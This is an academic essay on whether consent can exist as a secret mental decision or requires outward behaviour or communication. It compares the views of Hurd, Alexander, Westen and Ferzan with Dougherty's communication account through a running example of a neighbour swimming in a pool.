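# Consent as a State of Mind, and the Problem of Secret Consent

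## What consent changes, and what has to happen for it to exist

By consenting, a person makes it permissible for someone else to do something to her, or with her property, that would otherwise wrong her. Consent distinguishes a guest from a trespasser and a loan from a theft. Philosophers and lawyers agree on that much, but they disagree about what a person has to do to give it. Some think consent is a decision, so she has consented once she makes up her mind. Others think she hasn't consented until she has shown it in some way. Because people who decide to allow something usually say so, the disagreement matters mainly when someone decides but stays silent.

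Suppose that Jane owns a swimming pool and decides on Monday that her neighbour Jim may use it. She tells nobody and gives no other sign of her decision. On Tuesday Jim swims in the pool without asking her or knowing what she decided. Did he wrong her?

The legal theorist Kimberly Ferzan quotes a similar case in *Consent, Culpability, and the Law of Rape* (2016). It comes from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the American law of civil wrongs that courts often consult. A man tells one neighbour that he is glad to have all his neighbours use his pool, and another neighbour, who has heard nothing of this, goes for a swim. According to the Restatement, a court may find from that remark that the owner consented to the swim. Unlike the pool owner, Jane has told no one, so if anything makes Jim's swim permissible, it has to be her decision itself.

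### What Jane has the power to do

The usual vocabulary for this comes from Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918), an American legal theorist who broke rights down into simpler parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) defines the terms so that one person has a *claim* that another act in some way exactly when the other has a *duty* to her to act in that way. Jane has a claim that Jim stay out of her pool, which means that Jim has a duty to Jane to stay out. If he breaks it, she has a complaint that her neighbors do not. A person has a *privilege* to do something when he has no duty not to do it, so before Monday Jim has no privilege to swim in the pool.

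A *power*, in Hohfeld's sense, is the ability to change one's own or someone else's claims, duties and privileges. Philosophers call it a normative power when a person can exercise it just by choosing to. Promising is the standard example, since a person who promises to help a friend move house creates a duty to help. Consent removes a duty instead. When Jane consents to Jim's swimming in the pool, she loses her claim against his swimming, and he loses his duty not to swim and gains the privilege of doing so.

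Owners have several powers of this kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates with a computer. The owner may waive her claim so that others may touch the computer, annul the claim by abandoning the computer, or transfer the claim by making the computer someone else's. Jane only waives her claim, setting aside her right to object to one kind of act by one person. She still owns the pool and keeps her claim against everyone else on the street, as well as her claim that Jim leave the garden chairs where they are.

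Someone can therefore act wrongly even with another person's consent. The philosopher Massimo Renzo opens *Defective Normative Powers* (2022) with someone who borrows a friend's car to catch a flight. Because the friend agrees, the borrower doesn't violate the friend's rights, but he may still act wrongly if the trip is unimportant and the friend's family badly needs the car. Ferzan gives the example of a married man who doesn't wrong his willing mistress but still commits adultery. Acting without consent can also be permissible. In *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* (2019), the philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger points out that one may take another person's mug without permission if a life depends on it and the owner loses little. Whether Jim wronged Jane is therefore a narrower question than whether he acted well.

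Not every agreement, spoken or silent, has this effect. The person who gives it must be competent, know what she is agreeing to, and be free to refuse. Ferzan gives two examples where these conditions fail: a person agrees with a gun to her head, and a woman mistakes the man beside her for her husband. The right must also belong to the person who waives it, so Jane cannot give Jim permission to use the pool next door. How much knowledge and freedom a person needs is a hard question with its own literature, but it arises for spoken and unspoken consent alike. From here on, Jane is a competent adult who owns the pool, knows what she is allowing, and is under no pressure.

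### Two answers to what consent is

Heidi Hurd, Larry Alexander, Peter Westen and Ferzan hold the *mental-state view*, on which a certain inner choice is enough for consent, without any outward sign. Tom Dougherty, David Owens, Victor Tadros and Bolinger hold versions of the *behavioural view*, on which consent needs some outward behaviour, with or without an inner choice behind it.

In the first group, Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) write in *Consent Does Not Require Communication* that consent "is just the attitude" and can exist without anyone communicating it. Hurd takes the attitude to be an intention, Alexander a waiver, and Westen a kind of acquiescence, but they agree that Jane's saying "go ahead" would only tell Jim about a permission he already had.

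Calling consent a state of mind can make it sound like a mood. Ferzan objects to the old question of whether consent is something a person does or something she feels. People can do things in their heads, such as adding two and two or choosing a flavour of ice cream before they reach the counter. Jane's decision on Monday was a mental act of this kind. Theorists disagree about whether she must express it before it changes what Jim may do.

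Behavioural theorists think that consent must be expressed in behaviour, though they disagree about whether the expression has to reach the other person and what mental state has to lie behind it. Most of them also require an inner choice. The philosopher Jessica Keiser observes in *The Case for Consent Pluralism* (2022) that few people hold a purely behavioural theory. Dougherty thinks the consenter must communicate her choice, while Tadros thinks it is enough that she tries to, even if the message never arrives. Bolinger moves further from the mental-state view than either, arguing that communicative behaviour must ordinarily be enough by itself and that an intention to consent is not strictly necessary. These differences would matter if Jane had told Jim to go ahead out of politeness, without having decided to let him. Bolinger would ordinarily say that he had her permission, and Dougherty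 would say that he did not. But Jane stayed silent and neither showed anything nor tried to, so on all of these theories Jim still had his duty when he got into the water on Tuesday.

### Whether Jim wronged her, and whether he is to blame

Most people who hear the story will think rather badly of Jim because he used someone's pool without asking. Mental-state theorists argue that this judgement is separate from the judgement that he wronged Jane, and this is their main reply to people who infer the second from the first.

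*Wrongdoing* is violating another's right, whatever one believed at the time. *Culpability* is blameworthiness, and it depends on what one believed or should have believed. Ferzan uses two examples to show that either can occur without the other. A driver who accidentally runs over and kills someone may have done wrong, but he is not culpable. Someone who shoots at a dead man, thinking he is alive and meaning to kill him, has not committed the wrong of killing but is as culpable as any murderer.

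Jim can be in either position. Imagine that Jane has decided nothing, and that a friend down the road has invited Jim to swim and given him the wrong house number. He swims in Jane's pool in perfect good faith. Like the driver, he has violated a right and nobody can reasonably blame him for it. Now go back to the original story, in which Jane has decided and Jim has no idea. If the mental-state view is correct, he is in the shooter's position: he was ready to override Jane's claim, but by Tuesday there was no claim left to override. Bolinger, who rejects the view, describes it in just this way with her mug. If the owner has silently consented, the borrower does what is permissible, but he is still blameworthy unless he had good reason to think that she had consented. (The criminal law can sometimes reach such a person by charging him with an attempt.)

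A behavioural theorist can accept this distinction and still say that Jim did wrong in both ways, because on the behavioural view Jane's claim was intact. So the distinction does not show that the mental-state view is true, but it does answer one quick argument against it, which infers from Jim's presumption that he violated Jane's rights.

The word "permissible" is similarly ambiguous, because people use it sometimes about wrongdoing and sometimes about culpability. Ferzan prefers to tie it to wrongdoing, but adds that the choice matters little as long as everyone knows how the word is being used. The philosopher Derek Parfit preferred to keep several senses of "wrong". *Not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, reproduces his definitions, under which an act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, for someone who knew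 all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense if it would be wrong for someone who believed what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe, and whose beliefs were true. It is wrong in the *belief-relative* sense if it would be wrong were the person's actual beliefs true, however silly they are.

We need only two of these senses for Jim's case. An act is *permissible on the facts* if it is permissible given how things really are, and *permissible on the evidence* if it is permissible given what the person who acts has reason to believe. The second definition refers to what Jim has reason to believe, rather than what he believes, because he might have persuaded himself without any grounds that everyone on the street is happy to have him in their pools. In Keiser's example of how the two senses can differ, someone blows up a building without finding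 out whether there are people inside, and there turn out to be none. As far as killing anyone goes, the explosion was permissible on the facts but not on the evidence.

"May Jim swim?" is therefore two questions, one about his evidence and one about the facts. On the evidence he may not, and both sides can accept this, since nothing he had seen or heard gave him reason to think that Jane had agreed. Whether he may on the facts depends on whether a decision Jane never expresses can remove a duty of his, which the two sides dispute. Much of the shock at the mental-state view comes from mistaking an answer about the facts for advice to Jim.

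Keiser thinks this division overlooks that running an unjustified risk of wronging someone sometimes wrongs her. Someone who fires a partly loaded gun at a woman's head, not knowing which chamber holds the bullet, wrongs her even if the gun only clicks. She can blame him on her own behalf, which Keiser takes as a sign that he owed her a duty. If so, he has done more than reveal a bad character. Alexander, Hurd and Westen, whom Keiser is answering, would say only that he is culpable. Her argument is persuasive about guns and about sex, the case she has in mind. It is less persuasive about a swim, where the stakes may be too low for the gamble to be a separate wrong. Even where the argument succeeds, it shows only that Jim wronged Jane by gambling, and leaves open whether he also violated her claim over her pool.

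### What Jane has decided, what she would say, and what she would like

Jane's decision is an example of *secret consent*, an inner choice to permit an act that is not shown to the person who acts. In Renzo's more dramatic example, a father watches on a security camera as his estranged son is about to take money from his car. He cannot reach his son and does not want him to become a thief, so he decides to let him have the money. In Renzo's view the son does not steal, although he still disrespects his father by trying to. The father has to decide before the money is gone, because Renzo denies that anyone can consent to what has already happened. Likewise, if Jane had first thought about Jim's swim on Wednesday and found that she did not mind, she might have forgiven him, but she could not have made Tuesday's swim permissible.

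This differs from *hypothetical consent*, the consent a person would give if asked but has not chosen to give. Suppose that Jane has never thought about Jim and the pool, but would have said yes at once if he had asked. This Jane has not exercised her power, so her claim stands, and a mental-state theorist has as much reason as anyone else to say that Jim violated it, however well he predicted her answer. It is still true that she wouldn't have minded, which may be why the original story seems harmless to many people.

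Renzo discusses a harder case from the philosopher Mollie Gerver. A hurricane is coming, and Katya's neighbour is abroad and out of reach. His porch will be destroyed unless she enters his property and props it up. Knowing how much people care about their houses, she infers that he has decided to let her in, or at least would like to. Renzo agrees that she should probably go ahead, but he denies that she would be acting on the neighbour's consent. Her inference rests on what people in general would want, so she would draw the same conclusion even if he had decided, on a whim, to keep her out. If Katya may enter, the emergency better explains why, as it does for the person who grabs a mug to save a life.

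Wanting someone to do something is also different from consenting to it. Suppose this time that Jane is lonely. She sees Jim over the fence and thinks it would be pleasant to have company at the pool, but she worries that the whole street will expect the same, and she has not made up her mind. She wants him to swim but has not permitted it. Renzo imagines a device that reliably reports what other people desire. Someone who learned from it that a friend would like to lend him her car would still have to wait for her to decide, since she might not authorise what she wants. People can also consent to what they do not want. Bolinger mentions a host who lets someone he dislikes come to his party. Jane could likewise decide that Jim may swim while hoping that he stays at home, and on the mental-state view she would have consented.

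How firm this last line is depends on which inner state a theorist counts as consent. To keep her argument simple, Keiser uses a rough definition on which a person mentally consents to whatever she is not opposed to, but she warns that a serious theory might need something stricter. Under the rough definition, the lonely Jane may already have consented to Jim coming in, and so may a Jane who does not care either way, but neither has consented if consent requires a decision.

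## Consent as an intention or a waiver, 1996 to 2016

Hurd, Alexander, Westen and Ferzan all believe that Jane can permit Jim's swim without telling anyone. They disagree about what has to go on in her mind first, and so about how common secret consent is.

### Hurd's argument from autonomy

Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, wanted to explain how people can remove each other's duties simply by deciding to. Her explanation is that consent expresses autonomy. barnoldlaw's *Magic* (2019), a blog post, reprints the pages in which she outlines the argument. It has roughly five steps:

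1. Consent changes what other people may do because it expresses the consenter's autonomy.
2. Autonomy lies in the ability to alter rights and duties by willing it.
3. So consent is an exercise of the will.
4. A person exercises her will in her mind.
5. So a person who makes the right choice in her mind has done all she needs to do to change another's duties.

Hurd (2005) spells out the fourth step in *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, a later review of Westen's book *The Logic of Consent*. She reasons that if consent gets its force from being an autonomous choice, it must be a mental state, because a choice is a mental state.

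Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that choice matters to consent. In *Permissive consent*, Manson (2016) rejects the mental-state view but gives several reasons to think that consent needs something mental. In one of his examples, a woman nods and holds out her hand for a man to kiss. In a second version she does the same because he has threatened to kill her, and in a third because he is impersonating her lover. She behaves the same way each time but permits the kiss only in the first version, and a plausible explanation is that her state of mind was different.

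Opponents are more likely to say that the first step is incomplete. Bolinger accepts that consent lets people decide whether an act wrongs them, and that mental-state views look very attractive if nothing else matters. But people also want to assure others that an act is now permitted, which a silent decision can't do. If consent exists partly to provide that assurance, its link with autonomy doesn't settle what counts as giving consent.

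In the second step, Hurd uses "autonomy" to mean something close to self-legislation, in which free people write the moral rules that concern them. This differs from the usual sense of running one's own life, which a hermit can do with nobody around to permit or forbid anything. Even if we accept Hurd's definition, it covers more than consent. She names promising as the other way people alter rights and duties at will, so the same five steps ought to show that Jane makes Jim a promise as soon as she privately resolves to help him move house. Hurd doesn't believe this, since she joins Alexander and colleagues in a reply to Dougherty that agrees with him that a promise must be communicated.

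So a mental-state theorist has to explain why consent can be valid without being communicated when a promise cannot. A natural answer is that a promise creates a duty, while consent only cancels one. Westen also draws this contrast in *Some Common Confusions About Consent in Rape Cases*. Perhaps creating a claim takes two people, but a person can give up her own claim alone. Ferzan argues for something like this by comparing consent with abandoning property. This may be true, but it is an extra premise that the argument from autonomy does not supply.

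The gap lies between the fourth step and the fifth. A power can exist to serve people's choices and still require more than a choice to exercise it. A voter who has decided on a candidate has not yet voted. A man who decides to leave his house to his niece has not left it to her until he signs a will, even though wills exist to carry out such decisions. Hurd could answer that ballots and signatures exist because officials need proof. She allows that the law may have similar prudential reasons to demand visible behaviour before it accepts a defence of consent. Morality has no officials, so it might have no use for proof. But Jim needs to find out what Jane has decided as much as any official does, and the two sides disagree about whether that need matters to the existence of her consent.

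In the 2005 review Hurd also attacks the comparison between consenting and an umpire's call, which puts a player out whatever the umpire privately believes. She replies that even if saying "I consent" were always enough, it would not follow that saying it is necessary, because there might be a second, silent way to consent. That is correct, but it only leaves that possibility open. Her better argument, borrowed from Westen, is that a "yes" has its effect because of what it represents about the speaker's mind. This is a good reason to think that consent requires a choice, which many behavioural theorists already believe. Neither argument shows that the choice is enough for consent.

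For that, mental-state theorists rely more on judgements about cases. Ferzan imagines seeing a neighbour cut across her lawn and thinking that it is fine with her. He is doing just what she has decided to let him do, and it is hard to see what she could complain about. People who share her reaction will find the fifth step plausible, but the reaction then supports the argument from autonomy, not the other way round.

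### The mirror of a guilty mind

Hurd then specifies which act of will consent is, using criminal law as her model. Most serious crimes require both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. Under what she calls the *first identity thesis*, the person who consents must intend the same thing that the defendant's guilty state of mind must be about.

Hurd cites a Wisconsin battery case from 1891 in which an eleven-year-old boy lightly tapped the shin of a fourteen-year-old, who eventually lost the leg. The jury found that the younger boy had meant no harm, but the court held him liable because he had meant to make contact. If the first identity thesis is right, the older boy would likewise have had to intend only the contact to consent to the tap, without intending or even imagining the loss of his leg.

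The match is not exact, because some crimes require only that the defendant know what he is doing. In those cases, Hurd writes, the victim must have "as her purpose that which the defendant must know". Suppose Jim commits an offence if he knows he is entering someone else's garden. Jane doesn't consent merely by knowing that he is coming in, since people know about plenty of things they object to. She must intend him to come in. Where a crime requires only that the defendant took a risk, the consenter would have to intend what he risked. Hurd thinks this will seldom happen, because people more often accept a risk than aim at the bad result, and she leaves such cases aside.

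The intention must also be about the right act and the right person. In one of Hurd's examples, a woman has sex with a man she mistakes for the film star Robert Redford. She has not consented to sex with this man, however willing she looked. He may still escape conviction if her behaviour gave him good reason to think she was consenting, since he would then lack a guilty mind.

Hurd thinks the mental state is enough only for *prima facie* consent, meaning consent that counts unless something defeats it. Her opponents sometimes suggest that she claims more. According to her *second identity thesis*, the conditions that defeat consent are the same ones that would excuse a defendant from blame. Youth, insanity, involuntary intoxication and extreme provocation take away a person's capacity to make a meaningful choice, while threats from others take away her opportunity to make one. So if Jane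 were six years old, or if Jim had threatened to poison her dog, her private decision to let him swim would not give him permission. Hurd uses the same conditions for victims and defendants because she thinks it is a double standard to hold defendants responsible for choices made under conditions in which we would not hold victims to theirs.

Alexander (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent (II)*, thinks this second parallel is a mistake. Excuses are for people who have done something wrong, and a person who consents has done nothing that needs excusing. The law can weigh a threat against a crime to decide whether the threat excuses it, but nothing similar seems to happen with consent. Alexander asks whether it takes a greater threat to turn sex into rape than to turn a gift into extortion, and the question has no sensible answer. If Jim threatens to let down Jane's tyres unless she lets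 him swim, the threat is far too weak to excuse her for robbing a bank, but it is enough to invalidate her permission. Alexander concludes that someone who gives in to an illegal threat has not consented at all. This seems right, and it makes the mental-state view easier to accept, because nobody has to describe a terrified person as consenting with an excuse.

Hurd also applies her view to people who cannot express their decisions, such as a severely disabled person who, Manson reports, appears in her 1996 article and cannot communicate at all. According to Hurd, this person can still consent, and her consent changes what others may do to her, even though nobody will ever know about it. Many readers will think this refutes the view, because touching such a person sexually seems wrong whatever she is thinking. Hurd would agree that anyone who did so deserved blame, and in 2005 she describes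 him as substituting "hope (or indifference) for knowledge". But she thinks that he would not have violated the woman's right if she had consented.

By then she had also used the example against her opponents. If consent is an outward act, people who cannot act cannot consent, and she asks whether anyone wants to say this of mute quadriplegics. Their will is the only substantial power they have left, and she thinks it would be cruel to tell them they cannot make another person's touch consensual by welcoming it.

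The charge of cruelty is less persuasive than it first appears. By Hurd's own later account of promises, someone who cannot communicate at all cannot promise anything either. It isn't cruel to say so, though it is another loss caused by her condition. A silent power to consent would also do little for her, since no conscientious person could rely on it without a device that detected her decision. The example still gives Hurd some support. Suppose an old friend holds the woman's hand for an hour, and she has been longing for someone to do it. It sounds wrong to say that he violated her rights for the whole hour, but a behavioural theorist must either say so or find some other ground on which he may hold her hand.

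### Alexander's waiver

Alexander agrees with Hurd that consent is a mental state closely tied to autonomy. But he denies that consent is an intention that the other person act, and gives three reasons in a footnote.

He first doubts that anyone can intend someone else's act. Jane can intend to swim, but she can only hope or wish that Jim will, because whether he does is up to him. As stated, this objection is too broad, because people do seem to intend that others do things. A father can intend that his daughter learn the piano, and he shows it by paying for lessons and nagging her to practise. But such an intention normally involves doing something to bring the result about, or at least being ready to. The objection is therefore strongest against secret consent. Jane has sent no invitation, put out no towels and made no plans to do either, so it is hard to say how intending that Jim swim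 would differ from hoping that he will.

Alexander's next reason is better. Even if people can intend what others do, people who consent often don't intend it. He observes that we are often relieved when someone doesn't use a permission we have given them. For example, someone might tell a cousin he is welcome to stay for all of August, then be relieved to hear he has made other plans. A person who intended something to happen should be frustrated when it doesn't. Hurd might reply that Jane intends only that Jim be free to swim if he likes. That would be consistent with the relief, but freedom to swim is just the absence of a duty to stay out, so Hurd would now be describing an intention to give up a right, which is Alexander's view.

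This leads to Alexander's third disagreement with Hurd. On Hurd's account, the consenter intends an ordinary physical event, such as a touch or a swim, and a person could intend that without any idea of rights or wrongs. Alexander thinks the state of mind in consent could not exist without moral notions. The consenter, he writes, "only intends to forgo moral objection" to the act.

Eighteen years later, Alexander (2014) developed this view in *The Ontology of Consent*, where he identifies consent with the mental state of waiving one's moral or legal objection to an act. He thinks it is difficult to determine what a person must know about an act before she can consent to it, and that theorists have neglected this question. He does not think it is difficult to determine what motives valid consent requires. For readers who feel that "waiving" sounds too much like a spoken act, Manson quotes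 a second formulation from the same article, in which consent is "mentally accepting without objection" that another person crosses one's boundary.

Reports of Alexander's view differ slightly but importantly. Bolinger describes the state as deciding that one *has no* moral complaint, while Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, describes it as intending to *forgo* a complaint. Suppose Jane wrongly believes that a public footpath runs past her pool. When Jim walks along it, she concludes that she has no complaint against him. She is mistaken about her rights but hasn't given any up, and she could properly object as soon as she looked at a map. If waiving is to be an exercise of a power, it has to be what Dougherty describes, because a judgement that one has no complaint is only a belief.

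### Westen's acquiescence and Ferzan's "this is okay with me"

Westen came to the subject through rape law, where he thought courts used the word "consent" for several different things. His main distinction is between *factual* and *legal* consent. In some legal systems, an underage girl's consent is no defence to statutory rape, while in others she is considered too young to consent. The legal result is the same, but "consent" means her actual choice to have sex in the first case and a choice that the law will treat as a defence in the second.

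He uses *prescriptive* consent to mean an actual choice that counts as a defence. The person must have made it with enough competence, knowledge and freedom for the law to leave the decision to her. He contrasts this with *imputed* consent, where the law treats someone as having chosen although she hasn't. His example is the old rule that a wife consents to sex with her husband by marrying him. He says this rule still applied in some places.

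Westen says factual consent can be an expression or an attitude. He calls the attitude acquiescence, and it can take any of three forms. A person may desire the act unconditionally. She may prefer it in the circumstances, all things considered. Or she may be so indifferent to it that she is willing to let others decide whether it happens. She needn't have any control over the outcome, but she must understand what the act is, so a woman who thinks she is having a gynaecological examination has not acquiesced in sex.

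The first and third forms make this much broader than Hurd's proposal. Westen quotes her 1996 statement that consent is not desire but "the execution of a desire, namely, to choice". Bolinger remarks that no mental-state theorist counts simply desiring an act as consenting to it, but Westen comes close. He would presumably say that an unconditional desire leaves nothing to decide. By that test, the lonely Jane, who wants Jim's company but worries about the rest of the street, would not be consenting, though she would be if she had no worries.

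The second form led to an argument with Hurd about a case from Austin, Texas. In 1992 a man broke into a woman's home and raped her at knifepoint, after she had persuaded him to use a condom. A grand jury at first refused to indict him, apparently because some of its members took this agreement for consent. Westen thinks they confused two questions. The woman preferred to submit rather than be stabbed, which is factual consent in his sense, but she was not free, so there was no prescriptive consent and the man was guilty. Hurd agrees that he was guilty but thinks Westen's terms invite the same confusion. In her view, nothing of moral importance depends on whether a victim fought or gave in, so she would call the woman's state acquiescence and keep the word "consent" for choices that give somebody a right. Hurd suspects that the disagreement is largely about words. If so, her terms are better,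 because a jury that heard Westen's might think the woman's "factual consent" made the man innocent.

In 2004 Westen was less committed to the mental-state view than Hurd or Alexander. He argued that a legislature may define consent to sex as either an attitude or an expression, depending on what it wants to punish. Hurd complained that he should have had the courage to call the definition of consent as an expression confused. By 2016 he had joined her and Alexander in their reply to Dougherty.

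Ferzan calls her version "willed acquiescence", an internal choice to allow something. She adds "willed" to a word that Alexander had already criticised as too weak, since a person may acquiesce in conduct she objects to when she knows she cannot stop it. Ferzan thinks he has a point, but his alternative worries her because people rarely think about their rights. Someone who sees her neighbour on her lawn just thinks, "this is okay with me", not that she is extinguishing his duty to keep off it.

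Ferzan is surely right about how people think, but Alexander's view can accommodate it. A child who lets her brother ride her bicycle may know that she can't call him a thief when he comes back, without ever having heard of a right. She has given up an objection, even if she wouldn't describe it that way, and Alexander's second formula, accepting without objection, fits her well enough. Ferzan's own phrase, "This is okay with me", is too broad, because it can mean either that a person has made a decision or that she isn't bothered. Ferzan means the decision and says that the semantic details can wait, but some of them affect who has consented.

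### A reluctant permission and a swim that Jane cannot stop

Dougherty lists these four states but sets aside their merits because he rejects what they have in common. The differences between them show up when Jane's feelings about the swim conflict with her decision about it.

Suppose again that Jane decides that Jim may swim but hopes he stays at home, and that she decided this because refusing would be mean. Alexander can say that she has consented, because she has given up her objection and it doesn't matter whether she likes the result. Ferzan can say so too, because she insists that consent is "just a permission" and needs no enthusiasm. Hurd cannot easily say so, because Jane does not intend that Jim swim and will be delighted if he doesn't. Westen's position is unclear. Jane doesn't desire the swim, prefer it to Jim's staying at home, or feel indifferent to it. She is willing to let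 Jim decide whether it happens, which is part of Westen's third form, but he explains that willingness by indifference, and hers comes from a sense of duty. Like Hurd, Westen defines consent by the person's attitude to the act, but in this case Jane's attitude to her own objection is what matters.

Now suppose that Jane has decided nothing. She is upstairs with a broken leg and no telephone when she sees Jim climb over the fence. She is furious, but realises that she can't stop him and goes back to her book, intending to confront him tomorrow. Nobody should say that she has consented. Hurd gets this right because Jane doesn't intend the swim. Alexander does too because she has kept her objection, and Ferzan can agree with them because the swim is not okay with her. In its everyday sense, "acquiescence" does seem to describe a person who gives up and returns to her book, as Alexander complains.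 But Jane has none of the three attitudes on Westen's list. Her lack of control doesn't settle the matter for him. If she had been pleased to see Jim, he would say that she had acquiesced, even though she couldn't have kept him out.

A small change to the case makes the complaint harder for Westen to answer. Jane can walk and the window is open, so she could send Jim away by shouting, but the baby has just fallen asleep. She decides that a swim is better than a screaming baby and says nothing, still intending to complain tomorrow. She now prefers the swim in the circumstances, so she seems to have factually consented. Westen could reply, as he did about the Austin case, that she wasn't free enough for her choice to count. But nobody has threatened her, and people make free choices every day with a sleeping baby in mind. Ferzan's definition gives conflicting answers, since Jane has chosen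 to let Jim stay but would never think that it was okay with her. Only Alexander has a simple explanation of why Jim is still trespassing, which is that Jane put up with the swim without giving up any right.

Of the four, the waiver best matches our ordinary judgements. It also makes secret consent rarer than Westen's account does, because people often put up with things without giving up their right to complain.

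### Whether Jane has to decide anything

The four theorists speak of consent sometimes as an act and sometimes as a state. An act happens at a particular time, as when Jane made up her mind on Monday. A state can be a standing attitude, such as being easygoing about one's garden, which may have lasted for years without beginning on any particular day. Although Alexander talks of a mental state, Manson reads him as firmly treating consent as an act, something a person does and that cannot just happen to her. Ferzan also describes it as a mental act. But Westen's indifference looks like a standing attitude, and so does the "welcoming" that Hurd ascribes to people who cannot move or speak.

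If consent is an act, Jane doesn't have to be thinking about Jim while he swims, and can even be asleep. Her decision on Monday gave him permission, which lasts until she takes it back, just as spoken permission would. She only needs to have decided before he got into the water.

Ferzan's lawn example shows an awkward result of this view. She looks out of the window, sees her neighbour halfway across the grass and decides that she doesn't mind. In a parallel example, a man wakes to find a woman touching him, and Ferzan says that the woman does not wrong him once he decides to allow it. By the same reasoning, the neighbour was wronging Ferzan until she looked out and decided she didn't mind. If she had never seen him, he would have wronged her the whole way across. Many people will find this silly, because her relations with her neighbour did not depend on where she was standing. If consent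 can be a standing attitude, this problem disappears, because an owner who is relaxed about her neighbour crossing the lawn has been consenting all along.

But a standing attitude may amount only to hypothetical consent. To say that Jane is easygoing about her garden may only mean that she would say yes if asked. Hurd's argument is about exercises of the will, so someone who defends standing attitudes would need a different one, perhaps that an easygoing owner loses nothing when people cross her lawn. That may show that the crossing is harmless, but it does not show that she has used a power. Attitudes also change with mood. If Jim's permission to swim depended on Jane's current attitude, he could lose it mid-swim when she got a headache and regain it when the headache passed.

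A decision can cover more than the person was thinking of when she made it, which removes some of the awkwardness. Manson notes that consent may be directed at a set of people and a type of action. If Jane once decided that the neighbours could cut across her lawn, she doesn't have to notice each time one of them does, and a family who moved in last week may be included. If she decided that Jim may swim, she has permitted backstroke even if she never thought of it.

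It is less plausible that Jane has permitted a barbecue beside the pool. Nothing she decided was about barbecues, and she can hardly have given up an objection to something she has never considered under any description. It is hard to count the barbecue as permitted on any of the four accounts. Hurd's intention must have the act as its content, Alexander's waiver must waive a particular objection, and Ferzan's "this" must refer to something. Westen also requires her to appreciate what the act is, although the indifference he describes might seem to cover anything a person has no opinion about. Keiser's rough definition, on which a person consents to whatever she is not opposed to, would include the barbecue, at least until Jane noticed it and formed a view.

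Courts sometimes hold that people consented to things they never thought of. Westen's example is an amateur hockey player whom an opponent cross-checks, a serious but common foul. The law may treat him as having consented by going onto the ice, even if the possibility had never occurred to him. Westen classes this as imputed consent, a legal fiction. A mental-state theorist should readily agree, since the player had no state of mind that could count as consent to the foul. The legal scholar Kenneth Simons makes a related point in a new article on tort law, whose abstract LexBlog (2026) printed in July. He argues that disputes about the content and scope of consent arise partly because people fail to distinguish the several legal categories called consent.

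How common secret consent is therefore depends a good deal on the account. It is rare if Jane must intend that Jim swim, because people who want something to happen usually say so. It is more common if she need only give up her objection, because that also counts reluctant permissions, and one general decision about the lawn may then cover hundreds of crossings. If indifference is enough, the many people who have thought about their neighbours' habits and don't care either way have consented to them. And if not being opposed is enough, almost everyone is secretly consenting to almost everything that wouldn't bother them. Hardly anybody is exercising a power on that last account, so Hurd's argument supports only a narrower one, on which Jane has to have decided something.

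## The willing person who says nothing, 2015 to 2019

In *Yes Means Yes* (2015), Tom Dougherty rejects the assumption, shared by Hurd, Alexander, Westen and Ferzan, that a person can consent without showing it. He argues that consent always requires some public behaviour and that, when the stakes are high, this behaviour has to be communication. The stakes of a swim are low, so Jane might not have to say anything to Jim, but she would have to do something that other people could observe. The stakes of sex are high, and it soon became the main example in the dispute.

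### Consent as a promise in reverse

Dougherty's main argument compares consenting with promising. *Why Communication is Needed for Consent* (2016), a Philosophical Disquisitions blog post about the article, reconstructs it as an argument from analogy. Promises and consent are alike in the ways that matter, because both change what people owe each other, a promise by creating a duty and consent by removing one. A promise needs public communication, so consent probably does too.

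In Dougherty's example, Paula agrees that Tim may use her car while she is away, and Tim agrees to water her plants. Dougherty thinks it would be odd if Paula could give her permission silently while Tim had to speak to make his promise. He also imagines Paula writing to Tim that he may stay in her house and that she will stock the fridge. He says it would be odd if the permission existed before she wrote but the promise did not.

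A mental-state theorist has an answer to both examples. Paula is presumably lending the car on condition that Tim waters the plants, so her permission takes effect only when he agrees, which is also when he makes his promise. The theorist will accept that, before Paula wrote the letter, Tim could have stayed in the house without wronging her. Anyone who finds that odd has a reason to side with Dougherty, but people disagree about Jane's pool because some have this same reaction and others don't.

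Dougherty's deeper argument is about what promises are for. As Philosophical Disquisitions explains it, a promise lets someone rely on what another person will do, gives her some control over it, and builds trust between them. If a neighbour promises to look after her cat, she can go on holiday, but only if she hears about the promise. So both people need to know about the duty, each needs to know that the other knows, and so on, which philosophers call *common knowledge*. Communication is the most reliable way to produce it, especially when a mistake would be serious.

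According to Dougherty, consent has uses that depend on common knowledge. It lets people be intimate, change one another's bodies or property (as a surgeon does), share what they own, and hold each other to account. *Does morally valid consent require communication?* (Smith 2024) describes the argument about accountability. A person can confront someone who acted without her consent and expect him to make amends, but only if they both believe that she did not consent and each believes that the other believes it. Silence seldom produces this shared belief, since someone may say nothing because she agrees, is afraid, or has not made up her mind.

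The blog post notes that common knowledge can also grow out of custom, as when a neighbour has fed the cat every summer for years. Communication is therefore the most reliable way to get common knowledge, but not the only way. A larger gap in the argument is that even if people benefit from consent only when they know about it, consent could still exist when they don't. If an aunt pays money into her nephew's bank account, it is already his, even though he can't use it until he finds out. Dougherty needs the further claim that consent exists only where it can provide its benefits, and a mental-state theorist has no reason to grant that without an argument.

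### Giving up a claim alone

In their 2016 reply, Alexander and colleagues say that Dougherty is right about promises but wrong about consent. The obvious reason is Westen's contrast between creating a duty, as a promise does, and cancelling one, as consent does. If only creating a duty takes two people, the analogy with promises doesn't support Dougherty's view of consent.

We can test this reason on another act that only cancels a duty, releasing someone from a promise. While Paula is away, she decides that her plants aren't worth the trouble and that Tim needn't bother with them, but she doesn't tell him. Tim, who still thinks he is bound, forgets to go. If a person can cancel a duty in her head, Tim has broken no promise, although he was no less careless. Some people will accept this. Others will think Tim let Paula down just as he would have if she had still cared about the plants, and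 they have a reason to doubt that a person can cancel a duty alone. So the contrast between creating and cancelling duties makes the mental-state theorist's position consistent, but it doesn't show that the position is correct.

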